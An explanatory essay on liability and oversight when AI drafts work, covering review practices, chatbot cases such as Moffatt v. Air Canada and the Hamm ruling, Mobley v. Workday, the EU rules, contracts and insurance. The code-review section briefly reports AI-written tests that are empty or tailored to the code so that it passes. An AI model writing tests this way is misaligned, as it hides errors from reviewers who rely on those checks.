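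Her job then changes from recognising errors to anticipating them. She needs to know which mistakes the AI tends to make and how to describe them precisely enough for a program to find them. Her own errors also matter more. If she overlooks a wrong date in a draft, it misleads one customer, but if a rule has the wrong number of days, every draft that follows it will be wrong. She still has to read some finished replies to find faults that her rules don't cover.

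In Meta's system, approving the source of code changes can sometimes replace checking each change. Some changes come from conventional programs that follow fixed steps, for example to reorganise files. Engineers vet such a program once, and its changes then skip individual review because the program does exactly what they approved. When an AI writes changes from standing instructions, the results vary, so each change must still pass automated checks. The instructions must also have a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reverts or human rejections, and the system limits how many changes based on them can be released per day.

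Tests need checking too. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees complained that AI-written tests could be empty or tailored to the code they were meant to test. If an AI misunderstands a request, its code and tests can contain the same mistake, and the code will pass. For high-risk changes, *Beyond Code Generation* therefore suggests combining human-written and AI-generated tests, adding security checks and a review by the people responsible for the code, and releasing the change to a few users first.

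Review work can also move back to the code's author. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 27% named expecting authors to review their own pull requests before submitting them as one of their two most helpful strategies, more than named any other. Giving reviewers more context on what the author intended came next, at 26%. An author who has to explain a change is more likely to have read it. These are respondents' opinions, though, and the researchers didn't measure whether either practice catches more errors. Some firms have instead banned human review of code altogether.

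As routine checks move to software, people spend more time on questions of judgement. In the survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem. One interviewee, an engineering manager, was trying to persuade his team to treat the design document, not the code, as their main product.

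### How new evaluators gain expertise

Someone who writes specifications or judges designs needs to know how the work goes wrong, and people have usually learned this by doing the work themselves. A new employee at the refund desk might write a hundred replies and have a colleague correct them before she reviews anyone else's. If AI writes the replies, she loses that practice. Tate and Yang describe organisations that lay off junior staff or stop hiring them while their experts are overloaded, and ask where the next generation of reviewers will come from.

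Review has also been a way of teaching. When a senior developer explains what is wrong with a change, its author learns something for the next one. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% said that review now feels less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee said he had become "just a pass through" to language models, because authors handed his comments to their AI. Half of the respondents found review less valuable for learning new ways of coding, and 43% found it less useful for understanding the company's code, while 38% disagreed with the latter.

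These answers suggest that some opportunities to learn are disappearing, but they don't show that new reviewers are worse. Only 209 of the survey's respondents had started reviewing after AI-assisted coding arrived, and the researchers didn't test how many errors those reviewers catch. Agarwal and colleagues' theory predicts that people who write less code and receive shallower reviews will become weaker reviewers, but it also allows that they can learn from reviewing AI-written code if they read it closely. To test the prediction, researchers would need to follow newcomers for several years and compare the catch rates of those who first did the work by hand with the rates of those who began by reviewing AI output.

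Until someone runs that study, a firm has to decide how much practice to give new employees. The shop could have a new employee answer one request in five before she sees the AI's draft, then have a senior colleague go through the differences with her. Only 12% of Newman and colleagues' respondents had used or seen review training or dedicated sessions for sharing knowledge and tools. Such training takes time from senior reviewers, who are already the bottleneck, so an overloaded firm will be tempted to cut it first.

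## When does the company using the AI answer for its errors?

The customer who overdrew her account while waiting for her £80 will probably complain to the homeware shop. The shop sold her the lamp, told her when the money would arrive and chose the software that drafted the reply. She has no contract with the company that supplied the language model, and may not know which company that is. The shop may be able to recover some of its costs from the vendor, but the customer usually doesn't need to be involved in that.

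The law varies by country, but the customer generally needs one of a few legal grounds for a claim, beyond the reply being wrong. If the shop made her a binding promise, it usually has to keep it, however careful it was. Otherwise she might rely on negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care towards someone who was owed it. She might also rely on negligent misrepresentation, which is a false statement that leads someone to act on it, made without reasonable care to get it right.

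An employer is also usually liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them well. If the employee on the refund desk carelessly approved the draft, the shop is liable for her carelessness as well as for its own outdated help article. When a chatbot replies to customers directly, no employee checks the reply first, and some companies have argued that they are therefore not liable for the chatbot's mistakes.

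### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant the reduction after travel.

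Moffatt booked flights there and back at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link to the correct policy.

To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and caused a financial loss. The airline owed this duty because Moffatt was its customer.

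Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

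The link didn't save the airline either. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust the page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another. He found that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable and that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. With interest and fees, he awarded C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. (He seems to have added up the price of the two tickets wrongly, which cost Moffatt C$10.)

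If a court applied this test to the lamp case, the customer could probably show that the shop owed her care and that checking the bank's payment times would have exposed the mistake. It would be harder to show that she relied on the statement reasonably. A court might think it less reasonable to spend money because a shop predicted when a bank would pay than to believe an airline about its own refund rules. If she won, she could claim the overdraft charges, since damages should put her in the position she would have been in without the false statement.

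Other courts don't have to follow the decision. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares the tribunal that made it to a small claims court. Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline gave Rivers no information about how its chatbot worked, so he never had to decide how much testing would have counted as reasonable care. It also relied on its contract terms without supplying a copy, so the decision leaves open whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it.

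### A German clinic's chatbot

A more senior court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. According to the German law firm Härting, the court treated a chatbot's answers as the conduct of the company that used it, a seller of cosmetic treatments called Aesthetify. The company's managing directors are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training. The chatbot told users that they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and in other answers gave the directors two specialist titles that don't exist. A consumer association sued.

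Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers didn't come from any human decision. A contractor had built it and trained it only on the company's own material, which contained no such claims, so the company said it couldn't have foreseen the false answers. It also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes.

The court held that the chatbot was a technical tool under the company's control. It cited an earlier ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a company responsible for contracts its software generated, although no person had decided on each document. After the association complained, Aesthetify had switched the chatbot off, instructed it to answer questions about specialists neutrally and added a filter that blocked the word. The judges took this easy repair as evidence that the company had been able to control the answers all along. They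 also rejected the claim that consumers distrust chatbots. They reasoned that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company would hardly have installed the chatbot if its customers didn't believe it.

The association sued under a law against misleading commercial practices, so unlike Moffatt, it didn't have to show that anyone had lost money. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. The company faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach of the order.

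The association also didn't have to prove carelessness. Aesthetify had cited rules that limit a company's duty to prevent violations by third parties, but the court held that a chatbot isn't a third party. The judges added that the company would have lost even under those rules. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and a wrong answer about health care can have serious consequences. Since the fix was easy, the company should have made it before launch. The court also held the company responsible for what its contractor had failed to do.

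This additional reasoning is probably more useful to other deployers, because they can use it to decide what to test first. A homeware shop can predict that customers will ask about refund deadlines just as easily as a clinic can predict questions about qualifications.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads the Canadian and German cases as early signs that courts will treat chatbot statements like any other content on a company's website. The two cases agree despite coming from different legal systems, which supports this reading, but neither decision settles the matter. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the Hamm ruling was not yet final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The judges also left open whether a company is responsible for a false answer that a user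 provokes with leading questions.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule covers both vendors and deployers. Assembly Bill 316 added it as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026.

This doesn't make them liable for everything their AI does. The claimant still has to prove a case, and the statute preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. If the homeware shop were in California, it could argue that the customer would have overdrawn her account anyway, because the rent due was more than her balance plus the refund. It could also argue that nobody could reasonably have expected a late refund to cause this kind of harm.

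The defendant may also present evidence of comparative fault, meaning that someone else was partly to blame. For example, if the customer lost $100 and a court found her 20% at fault for ignoring a warning from her bank, she would receive $80. The shop could also point to the vendor's share of the blame, but it can't avoid liability by assigning a share to the AI.

The rule may change few outcomes. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defence. Its only example of an attempt is the Air Canada case, where it quotes a news report attributing the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. That example is doubtful because the phrase was Rivers's summary of an argument the airline had barely explained. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

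TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as too broad. They feared that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI's role, even evidence that someone else was at fault. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remain available.

A company can't argue that its AI acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did. The two arguments may still be hard to separate, because the same logs might support both. The strength of the second depends largely on how precisely a company has to foresee an error. The Hamm court, which considered foreseeability in its additional reasoning, thought it enough that the chatbot's risk of giving a false answer to a predictable question was obvious. If California's courts took the same view, a company would gain little by showing that it couldn't have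 predicted the exact sentence.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The two chatbots answered customers without anyone checking the replies. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm had to refund part of its fee for a report that its own staff should have checked. The firm had a contract worth about A$440,000 to review an IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Newsday (2025) reports that the 237-page report contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic papers that don't exist. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

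The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, hadn't caught the errors either when it published the report in July. When a journalist asked about it, Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, wrote to Deloitte and demanded an answer by the end of the day.

In a revised version of the report, Deloitte removed the false references and disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service. Invented references are a typical fault of language models, but Deloitte didn't respond when a reporter asked whether AI had caused the errors. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

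According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract's original value. This was the final instalment under the contract, so the amount may reflect the payment schedule more than the harm the errors did. An Australian senator demanded the whole fee back. The two sides settled the matter themselves, so no court decided what Deloitte owed.

In a letter to the head of the department, Deloitte (2025) apologised for the report and accepted responsibility for failing to follow appropriate review and oversight processes. A review procedure that a firm's staff don't follow is a poor defence, and may help a claimant by showing what precautions the firm considered appropriate.

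### What a record of human review is worth

Suppose the shop can prove that its employee reviewed the lamp reply before sending it. How much this helps the shop depends on what the customer has to prove.

| Basis of the claim | Does carelessness matter? | Use of a review record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shop's own negligence | Yes | Evidence for or against reasonable care |
| The shop's liability for its employee's negligence | Yes, the employee's | Evidence of how well she checked |
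| Breach of a binding promise | Usually not | Little |
| Strict liability | No | None on whether the shop is liable |

Negligence law requires the shop to take reasonable care, but not to prevent every error. The shop would have a decent argument that it took reasonable care if its records showed that the employee had the bank's payment times on her screen, spent four minutes on the draft and had recently caught 40 of 50 planted errors. But if the records showed that she approved 60 drafts in ten minutes, the customer's lawyer could argue that the review was a formality. If staff had corrected the same wrong payment time 30 times before anyone fixed the help article, the records would prove that the shop knew about the problem.

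The shop may also be liable for an employee's carelessness even if its managers did everything right, for example if she normally checks payment times but skipped this one. A human reviewer can therefore reduce the number of errors that reach customers without protecting the shop from liability for those that do. Whether the employee herself faces consequences is a separate question.

Strict liability means that a defendant is liable however careful it was. It often applies to makers of defective products, so it matters more for vendors than for a shop that only uses the software. Review is still useful if it prevents errors, but proof of review is no defense for those that remain. The Hamm order is similar, since Aesthetify would have had to stop the false claims even if it had tested its chatbot thoroughly. If the chatbot made the claims again, a record of careful testing could still help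 Aesthetify avoid the fine, which applies only to culpable breaches.

If a record of approvals might defeat a negligence claim, a company could be tempted to collect approvals without making sure that reviewers catch errors. Courts can discourage this by asking how well the review worked, not just whether it took place.

None of these cases tested that question. Nobody had reviewed the chatbots' individual answers, and Deloitte admitted that its review had failed. A more informative case would involve a false reply that a trained employee had approved after a documented check, with evidence of what share of errors she usually catches. A higher court would then have to decide how many errors a reasonable reviewer may miss and whether a company may review only a sample. The vendor's instructions could count against the company. Zendesk tells staff to review every suggestion from its drafting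 tool, so a company that approved them unread would struggle to claim that it had not been warned.

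## When does the vendor share the responsibility?

The homeware shop will usually have to settle the lamp complaint itself, but the company that supplied its drafting software may also owe something to the customer or the shop. There are four main ways to hold the vendor responsible.

| Route | Who can use it | What they must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct claim | The person harmed | The vendor broke a duty it owed them, such as the duty not to discriminate |
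| Product liability | A person with an injury or with damaged property or data | The product was defective and caused the damage |
| Regulation | A public authority | The vendor broke a rule, even if nobody came to harm |
| Contract | Usually only the deployer | The vendor broke a promise, or agreed to cover this kind of loss |

The lamp customer would struggle to use any of them. She could try a negligence claim, but English courts rarely award damages for a purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility for a statement and the claimant reasonably relied on it, and she has never dealt with the vendor. The solicitor Blomfield considers a stronger case, in which a company relies on a legal AI platform that wrongly concludes the company doesn't need a regulator's approval. The platform's confident, structured answers encourage users to rely on them, but its contract probably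 disclaims responsibility for them. Blomfield considers it unresolved whether courts would uphold such disclaimers when the software works like a professional adviser.

Job applicants may have a better claim, because American discrimination law can treat a vendor as if it were the employer.

### The job applicants who sued Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications, rather than the employers themselves. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday from 2017 onwards and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He says another job had the same requirements as the one he was already doing as a contractor.

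Workday argued that the federal laws Mobley relied on didn't apply to it, because they prohibit discrimination by employers and it was only a software supplier. But those laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024) held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a task they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. It doesn't matter whether the vendor does the task with software or with a person reading CVs.

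Most software vendors wouldn't meet this test. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in choosing whom to hire. But according to Mobley, Workday's software recommends some applicants and rejects others.

Lin relied on the wording of the laws and earlier court decisions, but she also pointed out that without the agent theory, some discrimination might have no legal remedy. At the hearing, she asked Workday about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool don't know it does this, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the vendor isn't covered either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

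Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue disparate impact, which doesn't require proof of intent. Mobley has to identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity that puts a protected group at a disadvantage. At this stage, Lin only considered whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would make a plausible case.

### Workday's reply that employers decide

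Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive, a trade publication, that its tools evaluate only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions, and that customers keep full control of hiring. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, points out that this is the reverse of Air Canada's defence, because Workday attributes the decisions to people rather than the software. Montgomery argues that the people reviewing applications tend to defer to the software's recommendation and don't see the reasoning behind it.

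Data can show how much the recruiters' decision matters. In a made-up example, 1,000 applicants under 40 and 1,000 older applicants are equally qualified. The software rates 300 of the younger group and 200 of the older group as strong matches. Recruiters interview half of the strong matches and 5% of everyone else. They interview 185 younger applicants and 140 older ones, so an older applicant's chance of an interview is about 24% lower, even though a person made every decision. The gap would disappear if the recruiters ignored the ratings.

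Workday also argued that it doesn't "recommend" applicants. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin noted that Workday's website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations" and that one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, labels applicants as a strong, good, fair or low match. She wrote that even if the software can't reject anyone by itself, Mobley makes the broader claim that it takes part in the decision.

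The order allowed Mobley to invite other people over 40 to join his age claim. Lin reasoned that the central question, whether the system disadvantages older applicants, was the same for all of them, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the system's output. This was a preliminary step with a low standard of proof, and its only effect was to let people be notified of the case. Over 15,000 people had joined by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

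### The ruling of June 2026 and what is still open

On 22 June 2026, Lin let the applicants add claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that applicants from other states can use that law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Workday argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin disagreed, because the California Supreme Court had already held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. The California claims are therefore more useful against a vendor, since the applicants don't first have to prove that each employer is liable.

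Lin also allowed a disability claim by an applicant who says the software screened her out based on signs of past illness, such as medical leave. She rejected a new race claim and a new theory about Workday's own hiring because the applicants didn't have permission to add them.

The applicants may find it harder to prove a disparity than to allege one. Workday tests its products for bias, but the applicants can't use the results. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, the same three lawyers report that a magistrate judge held in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the test data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The applicants will need their own analysis of who received which rating.

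They also want to represent everyone the tools screened, potentially millions of people. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed this and also asked Lin to break up the existing age group. It said that each customer sets up the software differently, that most had never used Candidate Skills Match, and that nobody had shown that its tools evaluated most of the applications. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, Workday also argued that the applicants hadn't shown that it made hiring decisions for its customers.

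The argument about differences between customers could matter as much as the agent theory. If 15,000 people have to sue separately, few will spend the money, and Workday will face little liability in practice even if the theory is right. Lin has scheduled a hearing on the larger group for March 2027. As of mid-November 2026, no court was known to have found that Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

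### When a score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union had considered a similar defence in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weightings secret, and said that its customers made the lending decisions.

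The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the bank's refusal had been the only decision, this restriction wouldn't have applied to SCHUFA. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

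Like Lin, the judges were concerned about a gap in protection. The bank couldn't explain the score because SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the bank's decision. Under the ruling, a scoring company needs one of the legal grounds that the GDPR allows for automated decisions, such as explicit consent. If it relies on consent or a contract, it must also let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result.

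The ruling is about data protection and didn't order SCHUFA to pay damages. To get compensation, a person must separately prove that the GDPR was breached and that the breach caused them damage. But under the judgment, having a human at the end of the process protects a vendor less. The protection depends on how strongly that human relies on the score, so an employer who interviews many low-scoring applicants would help the vendor's case more than one who formally approves each rejection.

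The homeware shop might buy a score that estimates whether a refund claim is fraudulent. If staff refuse almost every claim with a high score, the vendor could be making the decision in the Court's sense. But losing an £80 refund probably isn't a significant enough effect for the restriction to apply.

### When faulty software is a defective product

Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

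A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and how the product is affected by any ability it has to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by its own later update.

The directive covers only certain types of damage:

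| Damage | Covered? |
| --- | --- |
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work | Yes |
| Destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner uses it for work | Yes |
| Purely financial loss | No |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy, without other damage | No |

The table leaves out most errors that office software makes. The lamp customer couldn't use the directive to recover her overdraft charges from the vendor, and a job applicant couldn't use it to claim for a lost chance of an interview. The shop couldn't use it at all, since only natural persons can claim. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make some fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. National law therefore still governs most claims for financial loss.

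Now suppose that a customer in the EU asks whether her cracked lamp is safe to use, the AI's reply says yes, and she gets an electric shock. Her injury counts, but it isn't clear that the software was defective. The directive's introduction says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product because it printed dangerously wrong health advice. (The article told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.)

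A vendor could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is likewise just information. The customer could reply that her claim is about the software that generated the answer, and software is a product. Her argument seems stronger if the vendor sells the software specifically for giving safety advice, because software that gives bad advice then fails to do its job safely. Courts will have to decide when a wrong answer counts as a product defect.

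The customer has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor doesn't comply. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The vendor can try to rebut either presumption.

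If several companies are liable for the same damage, such as the maker of the drafting software and the supplier of a defective language model inside it, she can claim the full amount from any one of them. The companies could then divide the cost among themselves.

If the shop's employee carelessly approved the dangerous reply, the vendor is still fully liable to the injured person for damage that its defective product helped to cause, although it may be able to recover part of the cost from the shop. The vendor also can't use a contract to exclude or limit that liability. It could still argue that the software was safe enough when a person reviewed its output as instructed.

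EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so an injured person will sue under the national version. Countries can differ on some points. For instance, a manufacturer normally escapes liability if scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, but a country may remove that defence for certain products. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

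### What the EU's AI Act requires of each side

Regulators can act without anyone proving a loss. The EU's AI Act imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Software that drafts refund replies isn't normally high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider (the vendor) and the deployer.

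| | Provider | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
| Instructions | Explain the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | Use the system as instructed |
| Data | Check the quality of training and test data | Use relevant and representative input data, where it controls the input |
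| After release | Collect and analyse performance data | Monitor the system and report risks to the provider |
| Logs | Make the system record events automatically | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

For oversight to be effective under Article 14 of the Act, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although awareness alone probably won't prevent it. Article 26 sets out the deployer's obligations.

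The division between provider and deployer helps locate the cause of a missed error, though both can be at fault for the same one. If a recruiter can't see why the software gave an applicant a low rating, the provider may have designed the system badly. If she can see the reasons but has only five seconds per applicant, the deployer hasn't given her the support she needs.

Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A firm that buys a general-purpose chatbot to draft letters and then uses it to rank job applicants would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

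These duties don't apply yet. Montgomery reports that the European Parliament voted in June 2026 to postpone them for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for those systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The money doesn't go to the person harmed. She can complain to an authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation from the deployer, but the Act doesn't give her a claim for damages. A breach could still help her under the Product Liability Directive, which requires a court to presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule intended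 to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.

### What a contract adds or takes away

For an ordinary business error, such as a batch of wrong refund letters, the deployer's best route to the vendor is usually their contract. Holland & Hart's *When AI Decisions Allegedly Cause Harm, Who Bears the Risk?* predicts that lawyers will examine these contracts first when an AI decision causes harm. Four kinds of term matter most:

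- A warranty is a promise about the product or service, for example that it will meet an agreed specification.
- A liability cap limits how much one side has to pay the other.
- An indemnity often covers losses from claims by outsiders.
- A review duty requires the deployer to have a person check outputs before using them.

*AI Deliverables and Liability*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, proposes that each side bear the risks it controls. The vendor would be responsible for producing what the contract specifies, with proper testing, whether it used AI or staff. The customer would be responsible for the data it supplies, any changes it makes and any review it agreed to do. The vendor would therefore pay for a security flaw in code it delivered, but the customer would bear the loss if it fed wrong figures into a sound financial model or skipped the required approval.

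This is a recommendation, and many contracts give customers less. Morgan Lewis acknowledges that vendors of standard AI products still commonly disclaim responsibility for outputs and leave the risk with the customer. Customers have more bargaining power when they commission a specific piece of work, as the Australian government did with Deloitte's report, than when they subscribe to a tool that thousands of others use.

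Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms, for example, make the customer responsible for deciding whether outputs are suitable, including where a person should review them. With some exceptions, the terms limit each side's liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Anthropic also promises to defend customers against claims that its services or their outputs infringe someone's intellectual property, but this indemnity doesn't cover ordinary factual mistakes.

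### A $1 million loss and a $100,000 cap

Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for software that drafts its customer letters, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The software misstates a refund rule in thousands of letters. The company honours what the letters promised and pays compensation, at a total cost of $1 million.

| Situation | Vendor pays | Company bears |
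| --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor broke a warranty and the cap applies | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| The vendor broke a warranty, but a separate cap of $500,000 covers this loss | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| An uncapped indemnity covers the whole loss | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The vendor gave no warranty that outputs would be accurate | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| The company skipped a required review, and the contract excludes such losses | $0 | $1,000,000 |

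The first row assumes that the company wins. If it has a 50% chance of winning and would spend $40,000 on lawyers either way, its expected gain from suing is only $10,000. It might reasonably decide not to sue, and the vendor would then pay nothing for its software's error.

A higher liability cap is less useful if it doesn't cover the losses an AI error is likely to cause. Morgan Lewis suggests separate or higher caps for risks such as intellectual property infringement, data protection and regulatory violations, while ordinary defects stay under the general cap. A wrong refund rule is probably an ordinary defect. The first remedy the firm suggests for ordinary defects is to correct or redo the work, which would fix future letters but not the thousands already sent.

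The review duty is likely to cause disputes, because "human review" could mean a careful check against the refund policy or a single click. Blomfield expects courts to give little weight to superficial oversight, where a person approves an output under time pressure without examining it. A deployer that gave reviewers too little time might therefore lose its claim against the vendor even though someone approved every letter. The vendor and deployer could avoid many of these disputes by specifying which facts a reviewer must check and what record to keep.

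A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract, so it doesn't limit what a job applicant, for example, can claim from a vendor under discrimination law. However, the contract may require the deployer to reimburse the vendor for some third-party claims, so a deployer that reads only the cap could miss a larger risk.

### Whether insurance covers the rest

The insurer of the company in the example may pay the remaining $900,000, but some insurers now exclude AI losses, so the company has to check its own policies.

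Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, that arise from generative AI. Each insurer chooses whether to add it, so its existence doesn't show how many policies contain it.

General liability insurance often wouldn't cover a purely financial loss from wrong letters. Professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a firm's services, is more likely to, but AI exclusions have appeared there too. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to practically any use of AI. Under such an exclusion, a company could lose coverage because an employee used a chatbot to draft a letter, even if she reviewed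 it carefully.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. If an insurer had assessed a chatbot as 95% accurate and its accuracy fell to 85%, the policy might pay for the resulting losses. It wouldn't necessarily pay for a single wrong answer from a chatbot that was still 95% accurate, because the insurer expected one wrong answer in twenty.

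## What are employees answerable for?

A contract or an insurance policy may settle which company pays for an error in a refund letter. The employee who approved the letter could still lose her bonus or her job, even if no customer sues. An employee can face three kinds of consequences.

| | Who decides | What she could lose | What usually matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discipline | Her employer | Pay, promotion or the job | Her contract and employment law |
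| Professional sanction | A court or professional body | Her reputation or the right to practise | The profession's rules |
| Personal liability | A court | Money | Whether she owed the victim a duty and broke it |

Discipline is the most likely of the three for someone on a refund desk. In most of the United States, the shop could dismiss her for almost any reason that isn't illegal. A British employee with enough service can claim unfair dismissal. If the shop dismisses her for misconduct, it must have investigated properly and have reasonable grounds for believing she did wrong. When investigating the lamp reply, the shop would have to ask how she could have known that the bank takes five days.

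Personal liability is rarer because customers usually sue the company, which has more money. English law's limits on claims for purely financial loss also protect individuals. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), the House of Lords held that a managing director didn't have to pay for his company's careless forecasts because he had not personally taken on responsibility for them. An employee whose name is at the bottom of a refund reply probably hasn't taken on that responsibility either.

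The shop could in theory try to recover its own loss from her. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), an employer's insurers won such a claim against a careless lorry driver, but British insurers later agreed not to bring these claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. California goes further and requires employers to cover losses that staff incur doing their jobs.

### Lawyers who sign invented citations

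Unlike refund staff, lawyers answer to a professional body, and courts have had many chances to decide what lawyers are responsible for when an AI invents a case. The High Court in London considered two examples together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp and Johnson, 2025). In one, a junior barrister's claim for a homeless man cited five nonexistent cases. She denied using AI to write it. In the other, a solicitor filed documents in an £89 million claim against a bank, and 18 of their 45 citations were to nonexistent cases. His client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor hadn't checked it.

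The judges held that a lawyer must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research. They referred both lawyers to their regulators. They also thought there were grounds for contempt proceedings, which can end in prison, against the barrister. They decided not to begin them, partly because she was very junior and working beyond her competence, and partly because nobody had yet established whether the people who trained her, supervised her and gave her the work were also at fault.

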